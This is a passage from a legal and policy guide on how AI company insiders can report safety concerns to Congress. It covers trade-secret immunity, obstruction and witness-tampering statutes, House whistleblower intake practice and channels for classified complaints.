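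A company could answer that the section is about law enforcement, and that Congress usually names its members when it wants to protect reports to them, as it did in Sarbanes-Oxley. The engineer has the better argument, because Congress chose the word "official", which is broader than "agency", and did not limit it to the executive branch. A disclosure to an aide is probably protected too, since the section allows a disclosure to reach an official "directly or indirectly". But courts have not settled either point. The section clearly allows the engineer to disclose the material in confidence to her lawyer, so she can reduce the risk by having the lawyer send it to both the member and a law enforcement agency.

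#### What the immunity leaves out

The immunity applies to claims under "trade secret law", so a company could instead sue for breach of a non-disclosure agreement, and the insider would again have to rely on public policy. The section also does not excuse unlawful access to a company's files.

She may also have to prove that she qualifies, which may mean months of litigation even for an insider with a good defence. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but a federal court refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it lacked the facts to decide whether he qualified.

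Companies must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements made with employees since May 2016, or refer to a policy that describes it. A company that does neither cannot recover legal fees or punitive damages from the employee in a federal trade-secret suit.

### Losses that testimony does not prevent

A subpoena does not stop a company from dismissing a witness. She would need protection from a whistleblower or employment law that covers both her and the subject of her testimony. A subpoena also does not preserve her unvested equity, which she would normally lose with her job, or require the company to let her sell the shares she already holds.

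Congress does not pay a witness's legal costs if the company sues. Wynn-Williams has needed lawyers for an arbitration, a sanctions claim and a federal lawsuit, and she says event organisers and prospective clients have withdrawn work. A company with Meta's resources can put a former employee under heavy pressure whether or not it wins.

Statements outside the hearing room are the easiest for a company to attack. If a witness repeats her testimony in a television interview, legislative privilege does not cover the interview, and no subpoena compels her to give it. Meta's demands for sanctions concerned festivals and conferences. The Senate could publish Wynn-Williams's testimony, but she could not safely discuss it under the arbitrator's order.

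### A call, an invitation and a subpoena compared

| | Informal call | Voluntary appearance | Subpoenaed appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must agree** | Any congressional office | The committee, usually through its chair | The chair, sometimes with the ranking member or a committee vote |
| **Contract claim** | Depends on public policy or an exception in the agreement | The same, though a written invitation may help | Strong defence for anything the subpoena requires |
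| **Defamation claim** | Absolute privilege uncertain if no proceeding is planned | Absolute privilege for relevant testimony | Absolute privilege for relevant testimony |
| **Trade-secret claim** | Immunity likely for a confidential report of a suspected violation | Immunity possible in a closed session, but not for secrets revealed in public | Legal compulsion is the main defence; a closed session also limits the exposure |
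| **Dismissal and lost equity** | Needs a separate law | Needs a separate law | Needs a separate law |

An insider can move from one route to the next, but a subpoena does not protect what she disclosed before it arrived. In the first call, she can describe only which records the company has and where to find them, and save the confidential details until the committee has issued the subpoena. If the office cannot get a subpoena, she has to decide whether the warning is worth giving without that protection.

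## Prosecutions for obstructing Congress

Whistleblower laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley let an employee seek her job back or money after her employer punishes her. The government can prosecute a company or executive for interfering with a congressional inquiry, even if no whistleblower law covers the employee. It can also prosecute the employee if she lies.

### What the statutes punish

The main offences are in three sections of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Section 1505 covers obstruction of proceedings before departments, agencies and committees. Section 1512 covers tampering with witnesses and evidence, and section 1513 covers retaliation against witnesses, victims and informants.

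| Provision | What it punishes | Link to Congress | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1505 | Obstructing an inquiry corruptly, by threats or force, or by a threatening letter | An inquiry by either chamber or a committee | 5 years |
| 1512(b) | Intimidating, threatening, corruptly persuading or misleading someone to affect testimony or keep records back | An "official proceeding" | 20 years |
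| 1512(c)(1) | Corruptly destroying, altering or hiding records to keep them out of a proceeding | An "official proceeding" | 20 years |
| 1512(d) | Harassing someone and so discouraging testimony | An "official proceeding" | 3 years |
| 1513(b) | Injuring someone or damaging tangible property because of testimony, or threatening to | An "official proceeding" | 20 years |
| 1513(e) | Harming someone, including through their job, for giving truthful information about a possible federal offence | Only if the recipient is a "law enforcement officer" | 10 years |

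Section 1515, *Definitions for certain provisions; general provision* (2020) in the U.S. Code, defines an official proceeding to include "a proceeding before the Congress". A committee hearing clearly qualifies, but an engineer's first call to an aide may not. Section 1512 can apply before a proceeding has begun, but section 1505 requires an inquiry already under way. In section 1505, "corruptly" means "acting with an improper purpose", which can include lying or withholding a document. An attempt is enough, so prosecutors need not show that Congress was misled.

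### When questions from Congress count as an inquiry

David Rainey was BP's vice-president of exploration for the Gulf of Mexico when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven men. According to his indictment, he told a House energy subcommittee on 4 May that the most accurate estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels of oil a day. Ten days later the subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, sent BP fifteen questions. Rainey helped write the answers, which left out his own calculations of up to 92,000 barrels a day and estimates by BP engineers of up to 146,000. A group of government and independent experts later put the initial flow at about 62,000 barrels a day.

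Prosecutors charged Rainey under section 1505 in 2012. The section protects an inquiry by "any committee of either House", and he persuaded the trial judge that this phrase did not include a subcommittee. A federal appeals court reversed the decision. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. David Rainey*, Higginson (2014) reasoned that a subcommittee is one kind of committee, and that courts already read the same phrase that way in the contempt statute. Prosecutors also had to prove that Rainey knew about the inquiry. The indictment sufficiently alleged this because it described him briefing the subcommittee and preparing BP's reply.

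Section 1505 protects only a "due and proper exercise of the power of inquiry". Higginson warned that "unauthorized frolics" by part of the House might fall outside it, and relied on *United States v. Mitchell* (1989) to explain the limit. Two brothers had taken money from Wedtech, a defence contractor, to get their uncle, who chaired the House Small Business Committee, to stop the committee's inquiry into the company. The court upheld their convictions even though the committee had not formally authorised an investigation. In the passage Higginson quotes, the court said that formal authorisation "weighs heavily" but is not essential, and that courts should consider all the circumstances in deciding whether a committee was legitimately investigating a matter within its remit.

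*Mitchell* helps an AI insider because committee staff often ask questions long before a committee votes on anything. Rainey's case shows how hard it can be to prove that such questions were part of an inquiry. In *Congressional Gamesmanship Leads To An Acquittal In Deepwater Horizon Case*, Rainey's lawyer, Heberlig (2015), describes what happened after the appeal. He blames Congress for the outcome but quotes the judge's rulings at length.

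Rainey argued that Markey had written to BP on his own initiative, and that the full committee was investigating the spill through a different subcommittee. He demanded emails and testimony from members of Congress and their aides, who refused under the Speech or Debate Clause. Four other aides agreed to testify for the prosecution, but only on topics they had listed in advance. The judge upheld the privilege but dismissed the charge in June 2015, because Rainey could not fully defend himself without the witnesses he wanted. The judge also excluded the four aides' evidence, which left prosecutors unable to prove that anyone had authorised the inquiry.

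Prosecutors then told the judge that the witnesses would testify voluntarily after all. Henry Waxman, who had chaired the full committee, was ready to say that he had approved the inquiry in a private conversation with Markey. The judge refused to reopen the matter, and a jury acquitted Rainey of the remaining charge, lying to federal agents. CBS News also reported that the judge had dismissed the obstruction charge partly because Rainey could not subpoena Markey and other members.

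BP agreed in 2012 to plead guilty to a matching charge of obstructing Congress, so a company cannot assume from Rainey's acquittal that it can safely mislead a subcommittee. The acquittal does show that the constitutional clause protecting an insider's contacts in Congress can deprive prosecutors of the evidence they need to convict her employer. A committee can reduce that risk by recording, before it writes to the company, that it has opened an investigation and what the investigation covers.

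An inquiry run from a senator's personal office has weaker protection. Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Rules Obstruction of Office of Congressional Ethics Not a Crime* (2020) describes an appeal by a congressional aide accused of obstructing an ethics investigation. The court held that section 1505 did not apply because the Office of Congressional Ethics was an "office" of Congress, not a committee. A company could make the same argument about a letter from a single senator, and it would be strongest if the senator was in the minority and no committee had taken up the subject.

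### Roger Stone and the reluctant witness

Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Donald Trump, was convicted of tampering with a witness in a House Intelligence Committee investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Stone had falsely told the committee that Randy Credico, a radio host, was his go-between with WikiLeaks, which had published Democrats' stolen emails. He then pressed Credico to support the story or refuse to testify. In one message he urged Credico to imitate a character in *The Godfather Part II* who recants before a Senate committee, and in others he threatened Credico and his dog. Credico invoked his right against self-incrimination and did not testify.

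In November 2019 a jury convicted Stone of tampering with a witness under section 1512, obstructing the committee's investigation and lying to the committee on five counts. Before sentencing, Credico told the judge that he had never thought Stone would physically harm him. His statement did not undo the conviction, because the offence depends on the defendant's intent, not on the witness's fear.

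The four trial prosecutors recommended seven to nine years in prison. The Justice Department's leadership overruled them, and all four withdrew from the case. The judge sentenced Stone to 40 months. Trump commuted the sentence in July 2020, days before Stone was due to report to prison, and pardoned him that December. The case shows that witness-tampering law protects congressional witnesses, but that a president can cancel the punishment.

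### Is it a crime to fire someone for telling Congress the truth?

Section 1513(e) makes it a crime to knowingly harm a person in retaliation for giving truthful information about a possible federal offence, but only if the person gave it to a "law enforcement officer". The harm can include "interference with the lawful employment or livelihood" of that person, and the section applies to every employer, listed or not.

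Section 1515 defines a "law enforcement officer" as an officer or employee of the federal government who is legally authorized to engage in or supervise the "prevention, detection, investigation, or prosecution of an offense". An employee could argue that a senator's aide works for the federal government and that committees regularly investigate possible crimes.

The argument against this is stronger. Congress investigates to legislate and oversee the government, even when it uncovers a crime. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court repeated that Congress may not issue a subpoena for the purpose of law enforcement, a power that belongs to the executive and the courts. Section 1515 also names Congress in its definition of an official proceeding, but not in its definition of a law enforcement officer.

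The history of section 1513(e) supports the same reading. Congress added it in 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose civil whistleblower provision lists members and committees of Congress separately from law enforcement agencies. If "law enforcement" already included a senator, the separate entry would have been unnecessary. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. An ordinary member of Congress or aide therefore probably does not count as a law enforcement officer, although an officer of the Capitol Police would.

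The rest of section 1513 does not fill the gap either. Section 1513(b) protects people who testify to Congress, but only against bodily injury, damage to tangible property and threats of either. Until 1982, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, section 1505 punished anyone who injured a congressional witness "in his person or property" for testifying. Those words might have covered a dismissal. In *Haddle v. Garrison* (1998), the Supreme Court held that nearly identical words in a civil rights law allowed an employee to sue over losing his job, even though his employer could have dismissed him at any time. But that law protects witnesses in federal court, not in Congress.

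Section 1513(e) is more likely to cover an insider who suspects a federal crime if she also gives the same truthful information to the FBI. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company fired her for talking to the FBI, and the company could say it fired her for talking to the senator. Going to the FBI also does not help an engineer who is warning about a dangerous model but has no possible offence to report.

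### Three things a company might do

#### A threatening letter before the testimony

An AI company executive could violate two statutes by writing to a former engineer that the company will ruin her career if she gives her scheduled testimony to a congressional committee. Section 1505 expressly covers a "threatening letter", and section 1512(b) covers threats meant to prevent testimony. If the committee has not yet opened an inquiry, section 1512 is the better fit.

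It is harder to prosecute the company's lawyers for sending the engineer a letter. Section 1515(c) exempts "lawful, bona fide, legal representation services", so a lawyer can remind her of a real confidentiality agreement and say that the company may enforce it. The exemption would be less likely to protect a lawyer who told her that the agreement let her ignore a subpoena, knowing that it did not. A knowingly false statement counts as "misleading conduct" under section 1512, and using one to keep her away from the hearing could be a crime.

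#### A dismissal after the testimony

Now suppose the witness still works for the company, which says nothing before the hearing and fires her the day after. Sections 1513(b) and 1513(e) probably do not apply, for the reasons above. If the company wanted only to punish her for what she had already said, it has probably not committed a crime, though she may have a civil claim.

The answer could depend on why the company fired her. If the committee still planned to interview her colleagues, and an executive wrote that firing her would keep them quiet, prosecutors could argue that the company meant to intimidate those witnesses. They could use section 1512(b) or, while the inquiry continued, section 1505. Without a message like that, the company's intent would be hard to prove.

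A company may therefore commit a crime by threatening to fire a witness if she testifies, but not by firing her after she has testified.

#### Deleting records that a committee has requested

In the clearest of the three cases, a committee asks for the results of a model's biological-weapons tests, and a manager deletes them to keep the committee from seeing them. Section 1512(c)(1) covers this, and section 1505 may too. The committee need not have issued a subpoena, although one would help prove that the manager knew what Congress wanted.

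In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned an accounting firm's conviction for persuading employees to shred documents, because the jury instructions had not required a link to any particular proceeding. An AI company that automatically deletes staff messages after 30 days could rely on that reasoning for messages deleted before it expected an inquiry. Its defence would be much weaker if a manager shortened the period after a congressional committee's letter arrived.

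An insider can help here by giving staff the roadmap of company records, especially if it notes when she last saw each record. If the company later says it doesn't have test results that the roadmap lists, the committee will know what to ask next.

### Who decides whether to prosecute

Congress cannot bring any of these charges itself. It can refer a case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute and may have political reasons for its choice. As of August 2026, TRAC's *Obstruction of proceedings before departments, agencies, and committees*, a page from a group that compiles federal enforcement data, listed two prosecutions under section 1505 in fiscal year 2026. The section also covers obstruction of federal agencies, so the number involving Congress may be lower.

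Prosecutors must prove guilt, including the defendant's intent, beyond a reasonable doubt. That burden is much heavier than Sarbanes-Oxley's contributing-factor test. A case can also take years. Rainey's ended five years after he briefed the subcommittee.

Even a conviction would not give the worker her job back, and none of these sections gives her a right to damages. A civil claim is usually more useful to an engineer who has just lost her salary and health insurance. The threat of prison may still make executives and their lawyers more careful about what they write to witnesses and what they delete.

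### The witness's own exposure

An insider who knowingly and wilfully makes a material false statement to Congress can also be imprisoned for up to five years under 18 U.S.C. 1001, even if the statement was not made under oath. Inside Political Law explains that this law applies to investigations by any "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress", a longer list than the one in section 1505. A witness could therefore be prosecuted for lying in an ethics office's investigation, even though obstructing that investigation would not violate section 1505.

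Perjury, under 18 U.S.C. 1621, also carries up to five years in prison. It requires an oath and a material statement that the witness does not believe to be true. An oath before a subcommittee meets the first requirement. Higginson notes that the Supreme Court upheld a perjury indictment based on an oath taken before one in the Senate.

A witness who makes an honest mistake commits neither crime. William Saunders's forecast of catastrophic AI would not be perjury if it proved wrong, as long as he believed it when he gave it. A witness runs more risk when she states an inference as fact, for instance by saying that a company "never tested" a model when she knows only that her own team did not.

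Rainey's case is also a warning to technical witnesses. He gave Congress an estimate when the evidence was poor, and the charge against him rested largely on the higher figures he left out. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous should tell the committee about test results that suggest otherwise, and explain why they do not change her mind. She should say which events she saw herself and which she heard about from colleagues, and correct any error as soon as she finds it.

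A witness also has to keep her own records. Section 1512(c)(1) applies to witnesses as well as companies, so she could be prosecuted for deleting embarrassing messages to keep them from the committee.

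## How congressional offices take in a report

A caseworker or an intern may take an insider's first call, and each office decides for itself how to handle such calls. House offices can ask the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds for advice.

### The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds

The House created the office on 9 January 2019, in the rules package for a new Congress, and it began work in 2020. Devine, Jones and Whitty, who ran the office, explain in *Annual Report 2020* that congressional oversight often relies on disclosures by public and private employees, and that staff need to know how to work with those employees safely.

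It mainly recommends good practice and trains staff. It also advises offices confidentially on particular cases, helps them set up intake procedures and answers technical questions about whistleblower bills. It has no authority to receive disclosures, and it doesn't investigate them or represent the people who make them. An AI engineer who writes to it will get general guidance and a list of organisations that might help.

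The office began with a limit of three full-time employees and $750,000 for fiscal year 2020. The limit is now four employees and the annual budget is $1.25 million, according to *2025 Annual Report* by Devine, Jones and colleagues. The office spent only about 73 percent of its funding in 2025, so the staff limit may constrain it more than money does. A government shutdown also closed it from 1 October to 12 November that year, so a House office that received a difficult disclosure in those six weeks could not get its advice.

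### A report's path through a well-run office

Suppose an engineer believes her AI company misreported a safety test. The company said its new model gave little help with making a biological weapon, but she knows the testers used an earlier version.

An insider first has to choose an office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Whistleblowers* (2019) that people typically approach an oversight committee, their own senator or representative, or a committee that writes laws on the subject. Some approach several at once. GAO studied federal employees and contractors, but a private-sector engineer has the same choices.

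Staff may not recognise the engineer's message as a disclosure. One congressional aide who answered the Ombuds' 2025 survey called this a challenge for the people who handle incoming mail. An email about model testing could look like a constituent's opinion on AI policy. She can help by saying at the start that she works for the company and knows something it has not made public.

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practices for Working with Whistleblowers* (2025) recommends that staff who receive a report record the whistleblower's name, employer and job status, what she wants to disclose, whom else she has told and what she hopes Congress will do. Staff should also confirm receipt and tell her when she can expect to hear more.

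An AI insider may also need to talk about her visa. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, notes in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that many people in the industry are not US citizens and that an employer can retaliate through their visa sponsorship. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* has no question about this, but a congressional office could easily add one, since caseworkers routinely deal with immigration problems.

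#### A secure channel

Since early 2025, House staff have been able to use the encrypted messaging app Signal on their official devices. Members can add an encrypted form to their websites, and the Ombuds has developed another for committees. The engineer should use her own phone or computer, outside working hours, as Rep. Tim Walberg warns sources on his website.

Congressional staff should use official equipment and accounts. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds explains that if someone subpoenas an official account's records from the company that hosts it, the House's lawyers will learn of the subpoena and can contest it. They might never hear of a subpoena for an aide's private account.

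#### Jurisdiction and conflicts of interest

The office then decides whether the subject falls within its jurisdiction and could be a priority for the member. The Ombuds' online tool lists the House committees that may cover a disclosure. If the office does not want the case, it should refer the engineer elsewhere and close the file. An early refusal can help her, because she can try another office before she has handed over anything sensitive.

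The Ombuds' workflow has no check for conflicts of interest. An aide might own shares in the AI company, or hope to work there. Under the House code of conduct, aides who must file financial disclosures may not contact a federal agency about a non-legislative matter that affects a company in which they have a significant financial interest, unless their employer agrees in writing. But the rule would not stop the same aide from ignoring the engineer's email. The engineer can ask whether anyone handling her report has ties to the company, and the office can give the case to someone else.

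#### Finding a lawyer

Staff cannot give the engineer legal advice, so they should ask whether she has a lawyer and, if not, urge her to find an experienced one. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021) recommends communicating through the lawyer whenever possible, so that attorney-client privilege applies. That privilege generally protects what the engineer tells her lawyer, but not what the lawyer passes to Congress. A lawyer can still help as a go-between, for example by keeping her name out of the first emails.

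#### Verification and consent

Staff test her account by asking how she learned about the earlier version, which colleagues could confirm it and whether anyone has already investigated. The Ombuds also suggests looking for reports by inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. A private AI company has no inspector general, so staff will depend more on her colleagues, the company's publications and any records it agrees to produce.

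Staff should get the insider's consent before sharing anything, including with another congressional office. Before they send a letter or use her information at a hearing, they should let her review it for mistakes and for details that could identify her. In this case, for example, only four people might know the date the company switched versions. Staff should also remove hidden data, such as tracked changes in a document.

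#### Contacting the company

The office can ask the company for a briefing or send a letter requesting documents. A broad request protects the insider better than a specific one, but the company can easily answer it with a long safety report that omits the important fact. Staff could protect her and still get the answer by asking for a list of every model version tested over six months, with the date and results of each test. The company would have to identify the version it used, and the request would not reveal which test had prompted it.

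The office should then stay in touch with the engineer so that it knows if the company retaliates or she finds new evidence. A court case between her and the company could also involve congressional staff as witnesses or require the office to produce records.

### How many offices work this way

In 2025, 57 percent of House offices had at least one person take a course from the Ombuds, and 46 percent received advice on their intake procedures. The Ombuds gave 258 consultations on individual cases, up from 60 in 2020. Even in an office where someone took a course, an engineer who calls might reach a different staff member.

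Devine and colleagues measure the use of their services and how staff feel about them, but not what happened to the whistleblowers. In their survey, 84 percent of respondents said they had more confidence in working with whistleblowers, but only 8 percent said their office had strengthened its intake procedures. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted replied, and those who found the services useful may have been more likely to reply.

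The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, has complained that procedures, training and expertise differ between offices. Even an office doing its best to help may fail to keep a source's identity confidential, and the group considers the chance of getting no help "too high". The Ombuds can do little about this because House offices do not have to use its services or follow its advice.

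### When the House may reveal a name

Democratic leaders proposed Clause 21, the House rule on whistleblowers' identities, at the start of 2021. The Washington Times (2021) linked it to the whistleblower whose complaint had led to President Trump's first impeachment. Republicans kept the rule when they controlled the House, and it is part of the current Congress's code of conduct. The next House must decide whether to readopt it.

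The rule protects "personally identifiable information" as well as names, so a representative who referred to "the only woman on the company's biosecurity team" could break it. But the rule covers only people who report under a federal law that establishes a right to make protected disclosures to Congress. An engineer at a listed company who reports fraud under Sarbanes-Oxley should qualify. An engineer protected only by New York's whistleblower law would not, because that is a state law.

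Members and staff break the rule only if they reveal the identity "knowingly and willfully" and "publicly". An aide who forwards the engineer's email by mistake has not broken it. Read literally, the rule also permits an aide to tell the company's lobbyist the engineer's name in private, which could harm her more than a newspaper story. She should ask the office to promise not to identify her to the company either.

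The rule's exception for a two-thirds committee vote doesn't depend on the source's choice, unlike those for written consent and for people who have already gone public. The majority party seldom holds two-thirds of a committee's seats, so it would usually need some minority votes. The committee should warn the source before the vote if possible and explain its reasons in writing, but it can skip the warning if giving it would jeopardise an investigation.

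The House enforces the rule itself. According to the National Whistleblower Center, penalties range from a fine or reprimand to expulsion. An insider has little chance of winning a lawsuit against a representative who names her at a hearing, because the Speech or Debate Clause protects what members say there.

### The Senate's caucus and tip lines

The Senate had no rule like Clause 21 and no office like the Ombuds when The Signals Network published its guide. A Senate office can promise confidentiality, but the source has to rely on that promise. She should agree on ground rules with a particular aide before giving her name, and ask for them in writing.

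Senators who support whistleblowers can join the Whistleblower Protection Caucus, which Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, launched in 2015. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. It can promote bills and draw attention to a case, but it can't issue subpoenas or hold official hearings. The House has a similar caucus, which supported the creation of the Ombuds, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Two Years Later House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds Reports Success*. The caucus is mainly useful to an insider as a list of people to approach. The Signals Network treats membership as one sign that a member takes whistleblowers seriously.

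Committees in both chambers also invite tips directly. GAO found that congressional websites offered email links, telephone hotlines and online forms. A committee's tip line has an advantage over a caucus member's office because it may reach staff who can investigate. But the majority and minority often have separate staff and contact details, and only one side normally controls subpoenas, so an engineer should find out who reads the messages before she sends one.

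### Could staff check a claim about a model test?

The engineer's report contains three claims, some harder to check than others. The first is that the company tested one version of the model and released another. An investigator can check this from test logs, release records and interviews without understanding how the model works.

She also claims that the difference matters. The company might reply that the two versions were almost identical, or that the later changes made the model safer. To judge either reply, an aide would need help from someone who has run such tests.

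The third claim is that the released model is more dangerous than the company said. To check this, someone would have to retest the model, which requires suitable access to it, computing power and specialists in biology. A congressional committee has none of these in-house. It could establish that the company had described its test inaccurately without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

At the September 2024 hearing, senators did not ask William Saunders about his claim that OpenAI's models could be stolen, even though this was the easier kind of question. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed an independent body to oversee AI companies, which suggests that they did not expect committee staff to do the technical work.

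#### Fewer staff and no technology office

House committees employed roughly 2,100 people in 1993. Republicans then won control and made large cuts. By 1995 the committees employed fewer than 1,300, and the number has stayed well below the 1993 level. Both parties share these staff, who cover subjects from farming to tax. Many are lawyers or policy specialists. They may be very good at finding a contradiction between two company documents, but few have trained or tested an AI model.

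In 1995 Congress also stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of around $22 million. The office wrote long reports for committees on subjects such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology, often taking more than a year over each. It wasn't set up to check tips, but its specialists also briefed committees informally, so an aide who didn't understand an engineer's claim could ask one of them.

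Science fellowships fill part of the gap. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has helped place scientists and engineers in congressional offices since 1973, and about 30 now serve there in a typical year. TechCongress, a programme for technologists, began in 2016. A fellow with experience in machine learning could probably assess the engineer's second claim. But most fellows stay for about a year, and an inquiry can last longer.

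An insider may also want to know who pays the fellow. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through AAAS. An OpenAI engineer could reasonably ask for someone other than one of these fellows to read her report, even if funding a fellowship gives a company no influence over the fellow's work.

#### Whom staff could call

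The Congressional Research Service answers confidential questions from any member's office. It has about 600 employees to cover all subjects. Its analysts could explain how developers test models and what a particular result usually means, but they cannot demand a company's records or test its model.

GAO has a larger technical team. Its science and technology group started in 2019 with about 50 people and had more than 100 by 2022. The team includes engineers and computer scientists and has studied how companies develop and test generative AI. But GAO normally works for committee leaders and rarely has the capacity to take a request from an individual member. A full study can take a year or more. GAO has strong rights to see federal agencies' records, but it usually cannot compel a private developer to hand over records unless they relate to certain government contracts.

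The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has specialists who test advanced models, so it is closer to what the engineer's third claim requires. But it works with developers under voluntary agreements and belongs to the executive branch, which can decline to help a committee. Staff could also ask a university researcher or an independent evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Evaluators often depend on AI companies for access to models, and may have signed confidentiality agreements with those companies.

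Every such call could also expose the engineer, because AI safety testing is a small field and an outside expert might recognise her from the details of the test. Staff can lower the risk by asking a general question, such as how much a model's test results usually change between versions. If they need to share more, they should get her consent first.

Clause 21 may not bind fellows and consultants who help a House office. The House code defines an employee as someone whose pay comes through the House's Chief Administrative Officer, which seems to leave out a fellow paid by an outside organisation. The code treats consultants as employees for some rules, but not for Clause 21. An office that wants a fellow or consultant to read the engineer's report should therefore have that person sign a confidentiality agreement that specifically bans identifying the engineer to the company.

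## Classified and hazardous information

An AI insider may know things that would be illegal or dangerous to publish. Congress can receive this information, but an insider who gives classified material to the wrong office may lose her legal protection and could face prosecution.

The executive branch can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Most of what happens inside a private AI laboratory is therefore unclassified, even if it is alarming. But information from secret work that the laboratory does for the government can be classified.

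### AI companies on classified networks

In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements to put AI systems from eight companies on highly classified military networks. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) lists the companies as Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. More than 600 Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse the work, arguing that the contract's broad language left few enforceable limits on how the military could use the company's AI.

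An engineer who maintains a model on a classified network may see failures that colleagues without access never hear about. To work there, she must have a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and a need to know the particular information. Her employer has to sponsor her for the clearance, and normally only US citizens are eligible, which excludes many people in the industry. She also signs an agreement with the government to keep what she learns secret.

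More AI workers may gain access to classified information. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) supported faster clearance decisions or "one-time read-ins" for leading AI vendors and researchers, so that they could help counter foreign threats.

### The route through an inspector general

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors take classified complaints to Congress. Fisher explains that Congress tried to balance its need for information against the protection of secrets by accepting these complaints only through the House and Senate intelligence committees.

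Suppose an engineer's company supplies a model to the National Security Agency (NSA), and she discovers that the company falsified test results before the agency's analysts began relying on it. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* sets out the steps:

1. She takes the complaint to the inspector general of either the Defense Department or the intelligence community. The NSA's own inspector general can also accept it, but must pass it to the Defense Department's within seven days.
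2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the head of the department or agency.
3. The head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, she can contact the committees herself. She must first notify the head of the agency, through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

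A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within three or four weeks. The engineer cannot ask a court to review how officials handled it. But she can tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that she has filed a complaint and when, so that the committees can ask questions if the complaint doesn't arrive.

The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem or violation of law in an intelligence activity. Since a change in the law for fiscal year 2023, the matter no longer has to involve classified information (DeVine, 2024, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*). It must still concern national security and cannot be just a policy disagreement. Falsified tests of a model that NSA analysts use should qualify. A fear that the company's next commercial model will be uncontrollable probably would not, because selling a commercial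 model is not an intelligence activity.

Government lawyers used a similar argument in 2019 about the complaint that led to President Trump's first impeachment. They concluded that his communications with a foreign leader were not an intelligence activity, so the acting Director of National Intelligence did not have to forward the complaint. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The agency's head still receives a complaint before Congress does, even if it concerns the agency's own mistakes.

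### A complaint that took nine months

A whistleblower filed an urgent-concern complaint in May 2025 about the actions of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. It reached members of Congress on 2 February 2026, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wrote to Gabbard that their copy was heavily redacted. Her office had also refused to show them the unredacted intelligence report behind it, citing executive privilege. Three weeks after the complaint arrived, the whistleblower still had no instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

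Newsday reported that officials delivered copies of the complaint about Gabbard by hand, and only to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the top four members of the intelligence committees. Gabbard's office denied any delay. In PBS's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, her press secretary said the amount of classified detail had made the review "substantially more difficult". She also called the complaint baseless and pointed out that an inspector general whom Gabbard had not chosen found it not credible.

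The complainant should have received the instructions even if the complaint was baseless, because the law lets complainants contact the committees directly when an inspector general does not find their complaint credible. But the law sets no deadline for sending the instructions, so officials can block that contact by not sending them. Section 306 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, would require inspectors general to provide the instructions within seven days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees.

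A nine-month delay would be especially damaging to a warning about AI, because the agency might replace the model or extend it to many more users before the committees read the warning.

### Protection for intelligence contractors

The 1998 act created a way to report to Congress but did not protect people from punishment for using it. President Obama issued specific protections in 2012, but they did not cover contractors' jobs. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who leaked classified documents to the press in 2013, said this gap was his reason for avoiding official channels. Contractors gained specific protection against reprisals in January 2018, according to DeVine.

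The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (50 U.S.C. 3234) bars agencies and contractors from punishing a contractor's employee for lawfully disclosing a violation of federal law, mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The disclosure need not be in writing. Protected recipients include inspectors general, responsible supervisors, the head of the company, and the intelligence committees and their members. The section does not name other members of Congress.

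The section lists the intelligence committees separately from disclosures made through the 1998 act, so it appears to let the engineer approach them directly. But the disclosure must be "lawful", and an agency could argue that she broke the law by giving a committee classified details without first following the act's steps. DeVine writes that the protections do not cover disclosures that do not follow the prescribed procedures. The engineer can avoid this dispute by going to an inspector general first, or by telling the committee only unclassified facts until she has instructions.

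Enforcement is weak because the section leaves it to the president and does not give the engineer a right to sue. Under the process that Obama created for government employees, an inspector general could find that an agency had retaliated, but the agency's head only had to consider the recommended remedy. A review panel could then take up the case, but the agency could reject the panel's recommendation too.

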